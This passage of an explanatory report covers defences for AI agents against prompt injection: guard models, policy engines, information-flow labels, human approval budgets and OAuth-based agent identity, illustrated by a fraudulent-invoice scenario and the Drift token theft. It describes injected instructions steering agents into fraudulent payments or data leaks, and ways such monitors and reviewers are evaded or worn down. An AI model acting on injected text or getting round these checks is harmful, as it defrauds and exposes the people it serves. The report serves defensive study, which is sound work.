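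A guard model can also catch attacks that nobody wrote a rule for. Wang and colleagues compared ClawSentry with a free set of pattern-matching rules for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 58% of the time with no defence, 57% with the rules and 9% with ClawSentry. The comparison covered only one set of rules, and better rules might have stopped more attacks. ClawSentry itself relies on rules for most of its decisions.

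Unlike a model judge, a control that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the text can't be persuaded by an attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested such a defence against one adapted attack, which succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. One attack is weak evidence, and the defence also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed in the simulated Slack workspace from 47.5% to 20.8%.

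The two approaches are worth combining because they tend to fail for different reasons. If a guard model misses 10% of fraudulent payments and a rule misses 10%, and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. Adding a second guard model would probably help less, since the same attachment could fool both.

Combining rules with a guard model works only if the guard can't overrule the rules. In ClawSentry, a model can make a decision stricter but can't cancel a firm finding by the rules. For the invoice agent, the gateway would first refuse payments to any account missing from the supplier register. The guard would then compare the remaining payment calls with the clerk's request and hold the doubtful ones for the clerk to decide.

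## What can fixed rules outside the model prevent?

A policy engine always returns the same decision for the same tool call and the same records. But it stops only what somebody wrote a condition for, so writing those conditions is most of the difficulty.

Security engineers have used this arrangement since the 1970s under the name "reference monitor". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* lists the classic requirements: the monitor must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. A guard model with billions of parameters is too large to verify. The rules usually aim for least privilege, which means letting the agent do only what its current task needs.

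### A rule for the invoice payment

The accounts department could give its policy engine this rule:

```
on schedule_payment(supplier, amount, account):
    allow if supplier is on the supplier register
         and amount <= total of the matching order
         and account did not come from an email or attachment
    otherwise refuse
```

Suppose the order is for €4,200. The fraudster's copy of the invoice is also for €4,200, but a hidden line gives a new account number. The agent treats the number as genuine and proposes the payment.

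| Condition | Value in the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier is listed | The paper supplier | Pass |
| Amount is within the order | €4,200 against €4,200 | Pass |
| Account did not come from an email | Number taken from the attachment | Fail |

If the only conditions were on the supplier and the amount, the company would pay the thief, because the fraud changes neither. The condition on the account's origin stops the payment whether or not anything recognises the hidden line as an attack. It would also stop a payment after a genuine email about a change of bank, and the clerk would have to sort that out.

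If the supplier register contains account numbers, the company should simply compare the number in the call with the one on file. A rule on origin is more useful when there is no list to compare with, for example when the agent has to look up a recipient's address during the run. It is also harder to enforce, because a tool call doesn't record where an account number came from.

### Rules on a single call

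The simplest rule is a list of permitted tools. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared such a list with stricter monitors, using 33 variants of attacks that would work on an undefended agent.

| What the monitor checks | Variants it would let through |
|---|---|
| Tool name | 27 of 33 |
| Tool name and simple tests on arguments | 18 of 33 |
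| Tool name and hardened tests on arguments | 6 of 33 |
| Permissions for the current task, and where confidential data may go | 1 of 33 |

Simple tests on arguments fail for ordinary programming reasons. A test that checks whether an address ends in "papersupplier.com" also accepts "fakepapersupplier.com". Tests can also fail when a field meant for one recipient contains several, or when a number is written as text.

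Most of Aljumaily and colleagues' results come from simulations, but they also tested the strictest monitor with two small open models. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack runs, and the monitor let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%. The attacks were fixed in advance, so these figures don't cover an attacker who studies the monitor.

Rules can also depend on who is making the call. In attribute-based access control, each decision is based on properties of the caller, the action and its target. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. Its rules can use an agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool and its arguments, the target address, and the history of the session to allow a call, deny it or send it for review. A company could use such rules to reserve the payment tool for agents with an accounts role and refer payments above €5,000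 to a person.

AgentGuard sends each call to a central server for a decision. Luo and colleagues estimate that adding it to an existing agent takes about ten lines of code. The server can also ask a language model to judge a call, but this loses the predictability of a fixed rule. Luo and colleagues report no measurements of attacks stopped or tasks completed.

### Letting a model draft the rules

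Nobody can write rules by hand for every request a clerk might make, and a rule loose enough to allow them all stops little. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts a policy for each task from only the user's request and the list of tools, so no outsider's text can influence the first draft. The policy lists the permitted tools and the arguments they may take. Progent blocks any other call and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else.

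The first policy is often too narrow. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email, but the tasks on the list require reading other emails and posting on Slack. The drafting model therefore has to revise the policy using tool results, which an attacker may have written.

Progent checks each policy revision with a solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver tests whether the current policy already allows every call that the revised policy would allow. If so, Progent applies the revision automatically. Otherwise, the revision needs approval.

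Under this guarantee, an agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker controls the drafting model. Its value depends on the first policy and on the approver. The clerk's request contains no account number, so the first policy might allow payments to any account. If the hidden line causes the drafting model to restrict payments to the thief's account, the change needs no approval because it narrows the agent's permissions. A company can prevent this with a permanent rule that allows payments only to accounts on the register, because Progent doesn't let a task's policy override a permanent prohibition.

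On AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. On another benchmark, ASB, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful as before. But to simulate a careless user, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the policy in these runs, so the results measure how well the model drafts policies and provide little evidence about the guarantee. With the first policy frozen, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. With manual approval, none succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the approver would recognise a malicious address.

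*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* also tested Progent, using an adapted attack that described the malicious action as a routine step somebody had already authorised, to get the drafting model to permit it. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, whereas the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The researchers tested a single attack on one small agent model (Qwen2.5-7B), using eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo workplaces. In one workplace, the attacks failed even without a defence. The disguise may also have weakened the attack, because an agent is less likely to follow a malicious instruction worded as routine. The researchers didn't test attacks that used only permitted actions or attacks with automatically optimised text. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds tools of this kind, and their results haven't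 been peer reviewed.

Under attack in this test, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues didn't find this drawback. The small model also drafted the policies in this test, which may explain some of the difference from the results with GPT-4o.

### Rules that remember earlier steps

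The payment rule would let the agent pay the same €4,200 order twice, because each call passes on its own. To stop the second payment, the policy engine has to keep a record of the first. With such a record, a rule can also require one step before another. *FAVA* (2026), another system that combines a language model with a solver, counts a skipped mandatory check among the main kinds of violation. If the invoice agent had to confirm the bank details before paying, a hidden line with the false claim that this had already happened wouldn't satisfy the rule, because the engine's record would contain no confirmation.

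*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language that keeps track of which permissions have been used. In its main example, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once, at the address in a designated directory. Agenra uses up the permission before the mail tool runs, even if the tool then fails. This is the safe choice for a payment, because the money may have left before the connection broke, but it means that a legitimate retry also needs new permission.

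Rules are harder to change when the engine remembers which permissions an agent has used. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, the permission for B is listed first, and the engine uses the first permission that fits. An operator then widens the permission for B to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up the widened permission, so a job that deletes A and then B, which used to work, fails at B. The agent can also delete A twice, using both permissions.

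Agenra checks such revisions with computer-verified proofs. In a test on 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that kept every legitimate workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. The check does not establish that a revision is safe. For example, letting the agent send the report twice instead of once keeps every old workflow intact but also permits an extra copy. The proofs assume that the agent makes one call at a time.

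### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data can go. In Agenra, a label records how sensitive a value is, what categories it belongs to and whether its source is trusted. When an operation combines values, the result takes the highest sensitivity and all the categories, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Text that combines a private report with public material therefore stays private.

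Once the agent has read an attachment, it can copy the account number into a payment call, and a monitor that checks only tool calls can't trace where the number came from. Agenra handles this by having the agent refer to stored values. For the invoice, the agent would request payment to the account in the stored order record, and ordinary code would fill in the number. A rule could then require that the number came from the order lookup. This is stricter than banning account numbers taken from emails, since it also rules out those from web pages and old notes.

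CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text out of the planning. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts details from untrusted text when the program needs them. For the invoice, the program might find the message, read the attachment, look up the order and schedule the payment. The hidden line can't add or remove a step, because the program was complete before any model processed the attachment. It can still supply a false account number, so CaMeL tags each value with its origin and permitted readers and checks these tags before every tool call. A company could use this check to enforce the payment rule's condition on origin.

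CaMeL's protection depends on an honest request and correct labels and policies. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, no injection succeeded within the attacks CaMeL is meant to cover, and agents completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% without a defence. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. Developers also have to rebuild an existing agent around CaMeL, whereas they can put Progent between an agent and its tools.

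Some requests don't fit this design. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, the untrusted email has to influence the action, so CaMeL asks the user to approve it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises CaMeL for using Python, because error handling and other features of the language make data flows hard to analyse. It recommends a simpler language built for security.

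### What a shell tool does to the rules

Each of the invoice agent's tools does one thing, so a rule can test its arguments. But a shell tool accepts any command, and the same command can be harmless or harmful depending on what happened before. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then leaks the inventory by running the same upload command again.

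Tether runs each command before deciding whether to accept it. The command works on a disposable layer over the file system, and a proxy holds back its network requests. Tether records the command's system operations, translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks these actions against labels and rules. In the example, the copied report inherits the inventory's "sensitive" label, so Tether refuses the second upload. If Tether accepts a command, it saves the file changes and releases the requests; otherwise it discards both.

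Sistla and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of their policy, for instance that if a permitted run starts with no secret data in the agent's context, none enters it during the run. The proofs cover sequences of actions of any length, but they assume that Tether translates system operations correctly, which had to be tested. An AI agent told to get past Tether succeeded 40% of the time at first and never after three rounds of fixes. One of the gaps involved hard links, which give a file a second name.

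In replays of recorded coding runs, Tether stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Auto Mode, the guard model in Anthropic's Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy added to its instructions, Auto Mode wrongly blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught fewer attacks (89.2%).

The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action. Tether can't yet follow background processes or database queries, though it can block them. It also can't stop an attack contained in a permitted action, such as a malicious change to code the agent is supposed to edit. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, which probably improved the results. Because they replayed recordings, they couldn't measure how many tasks an agent would complete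 under Tether.

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, and many operators would want those edits blocked. Another 17 came from commands that opened secret files incidentally, such as a search of the whole disk. Tether couldn't detect whether the agent had used the files' contents, so it treated them as used.

### Who writes the rules?

Even with a language model drafting the policy, Sistla and colleagues needed repeated rounds of testing and revision. They note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took around five years of work. Proofs make such policies easier to review, since a security team can read one property, such as "secret data never leaves the machine", more easily than the 24 rules that enforce it. Toyoda and colleagues report that AgentFlow, another policy language, uses a solver to check policies.

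Proofs and solvers cannot supply a requirement that nobody wrote down. In Agenra's report example, a policy that requires only that content be "public" lets the agent send Alice unrelated public text. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule requiring the text to come from the step that removes the report's private fields. The agent could still run that step on an attacker's document and send the result. A further rule on the step's input prevented this.

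Somebody also has to assign the first labels, and most systems treat whatever the user types as trusted. If the clerk copies the new account number from the email into the chat, the payment rule will probably treat it as coming from the clerk and allow the payment. Missing labels are also dangerous. The deployed version of FIDES, another labelling system, trusts data that someone forgot to label. Treating such data as untrusted would cause more refusals, but the operator would notice the mistake.

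### Harm within the rules, and what refusals reveal

The payment rule would still let the agent pay next week's invoice without being asked. The company could prevent this by having the clerk pick the order from a list and allowing payment only for that order. It would be harder to stop a listed supplier from charging the full €4,200 for paper that never arrived, because the invoice could be the only false document in the agent's records.

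An attacker can steer an agent's choice among permitted options, for example towards a different but genuine hotel. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests because Progent isn't meant to stop them. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a fully compromised model got no severe action past the strictest monitor, but it still did something unauthorised in 23% of runs. It could write a false report with a permitted tool or put a phishing link in a permitted email. The average harm score was only 0.69 out of ten, but the scale rates the tool used and ignores the content, so a false safety report scores no higher than a trivial false report.

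Refusals can give information away. If an attacker can see whether the company pays or refuses each attempt, they can find a secret payment limit below €10,000 to the nearest euro in at most 14 attempts, by halving the remaining range each time. Errors can also leak information. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, shows that an attacker can trigger an error in the agent's program and learn something about private data from whether the later steps still happen.

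This conflicts with the practice of telling an agent why the engine refused a call. A detailed reason helps an honest agent correct itself, but it also helps a hijacked agent work out what to change. A sensible compromise is to give the agent a short reason, keep the exact limit in the log and stop the run after a few refusals.

### Asking a person

A rule can also require a person to approve a call. The approval should cover that exact call and work only once, as in Agenra. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a legitimate payment and then change the account number.

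Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful calls when fresh but tires with repeated requests. Each request multiplies the catch rate by 0.93, so it falls to about 44% after ten requests. A heavy ordinary workload lowers it further. With no monitor to filter the calls first, a compromised model that kept submitting requests always got a severe action approved. Even when the reviewer never tired, the model succeeded in 92.6% of runs.

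A fixed limit on requests makes it harder for an attacker to succeed by trying repeatedly. If a reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests and the mistakes are independent, an attacker who makes twenty requests has an 88% chance of at least one approval. If a rule engine outside the model refuses every request after the third, the chance falls to 27%. Aljumaily and colleagues call such a limit an approval budget.

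Reviewers helped more in the simulation when a strict monitor came first, but the benefit depended on which calls they reviewed. Asking them about the most severe actions changed nothing, because the monitor had already blocked every attack of that kind. Asking them about actions the monitor permitted after the agent had read untrusted content cut the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26. This took 0.57 requests per ordinary task, which would be about 34 a day for a clerk who handles sixty invoices a day.

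These figures come from an assumed formula for fatigue, so they are weak evidence about real clerks. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's policy revisions needed approval, which suggests that rules can keep requests few. They didn't study how attentive ordinary users would be to those requests.

A yes-or-no prompt is a poor check on the payment to the changed account, because the clerk may believe the same false notice that misled the agent. It would be safer for the clerk to call the supplier on the phone number in the register. If the change is genuine, the clerk updates the register, and the agent can then pay the invoice to the account listed there without an exception to the rule.

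## How can a service tell which agent is calling and on whose authority?

A rule that reserves the payment tool for the accounts department's agents works only if the payment system can identify the calling agent. A rule about which clerks may approve payments also requires the system to identify the clerk the agent is working for.

A service that receives a call from an agent needs to determine which software is calling, who runs it, who it acts for, and what it may do now. When a person logs in at a keyboard, that login settles most of these questions, but with an agent, answering one question doesn't settle the others. In the invoice job, the software is the invoice agent, the company runs it, it acts for the clerk, and it may schedule one payment to one supplier.

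Companies often give agents an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. Several programs may share the same key. Some companies let the agent use an employee's login, and others create a service account for the agent.

| Credential | Which software? | Who runs it? | For whom? | What may it do now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | Any program that has the key | The key's owner, or a thief | Unknown | Whatever the key allows, often everything |
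| The clerk's own login | Looks like the clerk | Looks like the clerk | The clerk | Everything the clerk may do |
| Service account | The agent | The company | Unknown | Everything the agent might ever need |

*Back to the Future*, by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people now commonly let agents use their credentials. This makes it hard to prove later whether the person or the agent did something. If the invoice agent pays a thief using the clerk's login, the bank's records show that the clerk made the payment. API keys are no better, since they don't prove identity.

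### How thieves used Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application access to their account without sharing their password. Once a user approves, the application receives an access token, a string that it sends with each request. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without the user approving again. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

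Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to other applications, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client notice from the law firm McDermott. Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

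Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the token theft, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out. Google published its warning on 26 August. Two days later it added that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

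Salesforce could tell that a token belonged to Drift and what it allowed, but not whether Drift was the one using it, so the thieves didn't need a flaw in Salesforce or a way to deceive Drift's language model. Larsen and colleagues list other clues, including the program name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" and addresses in Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A company that knew how Drift normally connected could have noticed the difference, although a more careful thief would have copied Drift's program name.

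One remedy is to make a copied token useless on its own. With Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, the application also signs each request with a private key, and the service checks that the key matches the token. NIST says this can keep many kinds of token theft from doing damage. DPoP might not have helped Drift's customers, because intruders who could read Salesloft's stored tokens might have found the private keys too. Storing the keys in hardware that never releases them would have been safer.

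### How an agent gets a token under MCP

MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth, for tool servers that require authorisation. Suppose the company's payment server is one of them. When the harness calls it without a token, the server refuses the request and returns the location of a file that names its authorisation server, the service that issues tokens for it. The harness opens that service's page in a browser, where the clerk logs in and approves the access. The authorisation server returns a one-time code, which the harness exchanges for an access token. The exchange also requires a secret that the harness created beforehand, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it. The harness then sends the token with every request.

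The harness must specify which tool server it wants a token for, so that any other server can reject the token. Otherwise, a compromised order server could make a payment with the token the agent sent it. However, according to Model Context Protocol, this restriction works only when the authorisation server supports it. It also wouldn't have stopped the Drift thieves, because they used Salesforce tokens on Salesforce itself.

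Each token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read". If a call needs more than the token allows, the server can list the missing scopes in its reply, and the harness can ask for a new token. Under Model Context Protocol, the harness is supposed to request the old scopes together with the new ones so that it doesn't lose access it still needs, so an agent's permissions tend to grow over a long job. An agent that needed to change one file may still have permission to change files long after making that change.

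This scheme is fairly good at identifying the user, who logged in and agreed, and the permissions. It is weaker at identifying which software is calling. In the current version, the preferred identifier for a harness is a web address where its maker publishes a description of it. The authorisation server can fetch the description and show the clerk where the code will go. But a program on the clerk's own laptop can pose as a well-known harness that runs there, and according to the specification, the published description can't prevent this by itself. Under Model Context Protocol, harnesses should also give their name in every request, but they fill it in themselves, so the name is useful in a log but can't prove which software is calling.

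Local tool servers shouldn't use this scheme at all. They take their credentials from the machine's settings, which often means a long-lived API key.

A company may not want each employee to approve every tool server. An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which the Model Context Protocol blog now describes as stable, lets the company set up access centrally. An administrator then decides instead of the employee. The administrator is better placed to judge a tool server but knows less about what the employee needs that day.

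### The invoice as a token exchange

MCP bans servers from passing tokens on, so the payment server can't forward the agent's token to the bank and needs a separate one. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another.

An agent acting for a clerk can do so by impersonation or by delegation. If it impersonates the clerk, it receives a token that makes the two indistinguishable to the service. With delegation, the token identifies both, so the service can tell that the agent is acting on the clerk's behalf.

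In the invoice job, the clerk has logged in and has a token, and the invoice agent has its own. To look up the order, the agent sends both to the company's authorisation server, the clerk's as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token", and asks for permission to read orders on the order server. The authorisation server checks both tokens. If the clerk's token includes a may_act field, which lists who may act for the clerk, the authorisation server can also check that the agent is listed. It then issues a new token with the clerk as subject and the agent as actor. If the agent had sent only the clerk's token, the new token could only have allowed impersonation.

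Suppose the company has a separate payment agent, and the invoice agent asks it to schedule the payment. The invoice agent first obtains a token that is valid only at the payment agent. The payment agent submits that token as the subject token and its own as the actor token, and receives a token for the payment server in exchange.

| Field | Token for the order lookup | Token for calling the payment agent | Token for the payment |
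|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Current actor | Invoice agent | Invoice agent | Payment agent |
| Earlier actor | None | None | Invoice agent |
| Valid at | Order server | Payment agent | Payment server |
| Permission | Read orders | Schedule payments | Schedule payments |

A thief who copies the token for looking up orders can't use it to make payments. The payment server can also record that the payment agent acted for the clerk at the invoice agent's request, details that a service account wouldn't have shown.

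None of the three tokens records what the clerk asked for. The "schedule payments" permission covers a payment to the thief as well as one to the supplier, so an agent misled by a hidden line in an invoice becomes a confused deputy with valid credentials. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more precise permissions, so a token could be valid only for paying €4,200 to a particular account. Somebody still has to supply the account number, and if the agent takes it from the attachment, the token will authorize payment to the wrong account.

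### What the earlier actors are good for

Under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to allow a call must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only".

Because the invoice agent reads email from strangers, a company might want the payment server to refuse any payment that passed through that agent unless a clerk has approved it. The payment server isn't allowed to apply that rule, because the invoice agent is an earlier actor in the payment's token. The company could apply the rule at the authorisation server instead. When the payment agent exchanges its token there, the invoice agent is still the current actor, so the authorisation server can refuse the exchange or require approval. With a third agent in the chain, the invoice agent would already be an earlier actor by the last exchange, so the authorisation server would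 have to apply the rule at an earlier exchange.

The restriction is reasonable given how few checks the standard requires on the chain. The list of earlier actors is only as reliable as the authorisation server that wrote it. Jones and colleagues require that server to validate the subject token and the actor token, but not to check that they belong to the same job. A compromised agent that has collected tokens from two jobs could submit the clerk's token from one and another agent's token from the other. If the server accepts the pair, it will issue a validly signed token that records a handover that never happened. Operators can refuse such pairs, but they may apply different checks, and a service that receives the token has no standard way to find out which checks were made.

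The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has received several proposed fixes. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a delegation path over several exchanges. They define six profiles, which differ in how much of the path they disclose and in whether it is verified or only declared. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to represent actors in several kinds of token, and leaves the history of earlier actors' keys to a companion draft, the IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026).

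These are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which the IETF hasn't endorsed. A draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. These versions expire on 17 December, 1 November and 29 October 2026 respectively. A company can build on one of them today, but it may have to rebuild when the details change, and its business partners may have chosen another.

### What a website can learn from a signed request

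OAuth assumes that the service has an account for the user, or at least some arrangement with whoever issues the token. A website that an agent visits to compare paper prices usually has neither. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by the name given in the request, which anyone can fake, or by network address. Addresses change, and customers of the same cloud provider may share them.

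In May 2025 Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, in which an agent's operator signs the agent's requests. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard the IETF published in 2024 for signing parts of a web request. The operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed location on its domain. For each request, the agent's software signs the website's name, the time of signing and an expiry time. It adds the signature and a pointer to the operator's domain to the request's headers. The website fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.

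A valid signature shows that somebody with the operator's private key recently signed a request for this website. If the key belongs to OpenAI's domain, the website can be fairly sure that OpenAI's systems sent the request. The signature therefore identifies the agent's operator, and often the product, but not the user. It also doesn't show that a user asked for anything or that the agent is behaving well, since an agent that has just read a hidden instruction still signs its requests correctly. The signature protects only the parts of the request that it covers. If it covers the website's name but not the body, an intermediary that handles the decrypted request could alter the body without invalidating the signature. Someone who copies a signed request might also be able to resend it before it expires, unless the website tracks the signatures it has already received.

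Adoption of request signing began with companies that already had a large share of the traffic. OpenAI signs the requests of ChatGPT agent, its product for browsing and acting on websites. In August 2025 Cloudflare added a "signed agents" category to its bot controls, and its first members included ChatGPT agent and Goose, an agent from the payments company Block. Amazon added signing to its hosted browser for agents later that year. The IETF has set up a working group on the subject. These announcements show that signing works at scale, but they don't show what share of agents sign, and a hostile agent can leave the signature off.

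### Who decides which agents get in?

A signature is useful only if the website's owner can judge whether to trust the signer, and few owners can research every operator. Most will probably accept the default list of whichever company filters their traffic. Cloudflare says it handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, so its list matters a great deal. It also helped write the proposal and sells a service that lets websites charge crawlers. Critics objected in 2025 that agents would have to register with a private company before they could use much of the web.

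The signing scheme itself doesn't require this. Any operator can publish a key without asking permission, and any website can check it without Cloudflare. Companies that filter traffic already had much the same power, because they were blocking automated visitors by address and behaviour. Signatures at least give a wrongly blocked operator a good way to prove who it is, which it didn't have before.

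The concern is still justified for small operators. A programmer who runs an agent from a personal domain can sign requests as well as OpenAI can, but websites won't recognize the domain. If websites treat unknown signers like unsigned traffic, and unsigned traffic like an attack, signing will mostly help agents from large companies. Published criteria for the default lists, a way to appeal and several competing lists would reduce the problem. The signature standard includes none of these, so they depend on the companies that run the lists.

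### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate is a statement of what an agent may buy, signed with the user's key. Google published the best-known version in September 2025 as part of its Agent Payments Protocol. If the user is present, they sign the exact purchase, including the price. If the agent will buy later, the user signs the conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. The seller and the payment company can check the signature and compare the mandate with the purchase.

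Mandates are narrower than most OAuth scopes and leave evidence for a later dispute. If the clerk signed a mandate to pay €4,200 to the account on the supplier register, a payment to the thief wouldn't match it. But a mandate proves only that someone signed it with the clerk's key. If the clerk approved a screen that already showed the thief's account number, the mandate would match the fraudulent payment, and the company might find it harder to get its money back. The protocol was also designed mainly for shopping, so a company that pays invoices by bank transfer can't assume that its bank will accept mandates.

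### What NIST has produced so far

In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which demonstrates security technology using commercial products, asked for comments on a possible project about agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, and how to limit an agent to what it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to tie its actions to a person's approval in a record that nobody can alter.

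NIST lists existing standards including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities. It plans to start with agents inside companies, where the operator controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so the first results won't help a website decide which visiting agents to admit.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Some came from companies that would benefit from new identity requirements, such as SpruceID, which builds software for digital credentials and submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026). Support from such companies for new credentials is weak evidence that the credentials are needed, though their advice may still be right.

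NIST ran a separate consultation on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found broad support, including from Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation, for giving each agent its own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. The respondents agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

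The project has so far produced a summary of the comments, an online collection of resources, and blog posts such as *Back to the Future*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". It still lists the project as soliciting comments, now through continuous feedback instead of a fixed comment period. Galluzzo is due to speak about the next steps on 10 November 2026. The planned end product, a practice guide with worked examples from NIST's laboratories, is not yet available to companies deploying agents.

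### Withdrawing authority during a run

Suppose the company suspends the clerk's account while the invoice agent is working. The tokens that the agent obtained earlier may keep working, so the payment agent could still have a valid token after the clerk's own token has become invalid. RFC 8693 treats a token exchange as a single event that doesn't closely link the new token to the old one. An authorisation server may pass on a revocation, but the standard doesn't make this a general feature.

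Short-lived access tokens limit the damage an agent can do after a company decides to cut off its access. An agent that makes one call per second could make 3,600 more calls with a token that lasts an hour, but only 60 with one that lasts a minute. MCP recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't specify a lifetime. Shorter lifetimes mean the agent has to request new tokens more often. If it can do that with a refresh token, the company has to revoke the refresh token as well. For stricter control, a service can ask the authorisation server before each call whether the token is still valid. That delays every call, and the agents stop working if the authorisation server fails.

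The company must also be able to stop the right agent. In the Drift case, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token for the Salesforce connection, which cut off legitimate users along with the thieves. A company that issues separate tokens for each run can stop one run and let the others continue.

### Authority and privacy between companies

Most of these methods work best inside one company, where a single authorisation server has records of the clerk, the agents and the payment server. The invoice agent also contacts the supplier's agent to confirm the bank details. An A2A Agent Card can describe how to log in, but the invoice agent still needs a credential that the supplier accepts. The supplier's authorisation server has no record of the clerk, and the supplier has no particular reason to trust tokens from the customer's server. Two companies that trade regularly can exchange keys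 and agree on what each other's tokens mean. That becomes impractical for an agent that deals with hundreds of suppliers, or with one it has just found.

Consumers' agents are even harder to identify, because no company manages them. NIST notes that if people give an agent their own passwords, a business may be unable to tell the agent from the person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but that work is at an early stage.

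A complete delegation chain would help the supplier investigate a disputed request, but it would also reveal the clerk's name and the customer's internal agents. Over many requests, the supplier could work out who handles which orders and when they work. Jones and colleagues advise including as little data as necessary, which may mean using a pseudonym for the user. Prasad and colleagues offer profiles that disclose only part of the chain. For the invoice, the customer could send the supplier a pseudonym and keep the clerk's name in its own log. If a request turned out to be fraudulent, the supplier would depend on the customer to look up the name.

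## What new risks arise when agents message each other?

An invoice agent can receive the wrong bank details even after it and the supplier's agent have verified each other's identity. An intruder who controls the supplier's agent can make it send a thief's account number from the right address over a valid connection.

Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol the two agents use, reached its first stable version in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that companies use it in supply chains and financial services, and that Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. The foundation hosts the protocol, so it benefits if adoption looks strong.

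### An A2A exchange, step by step

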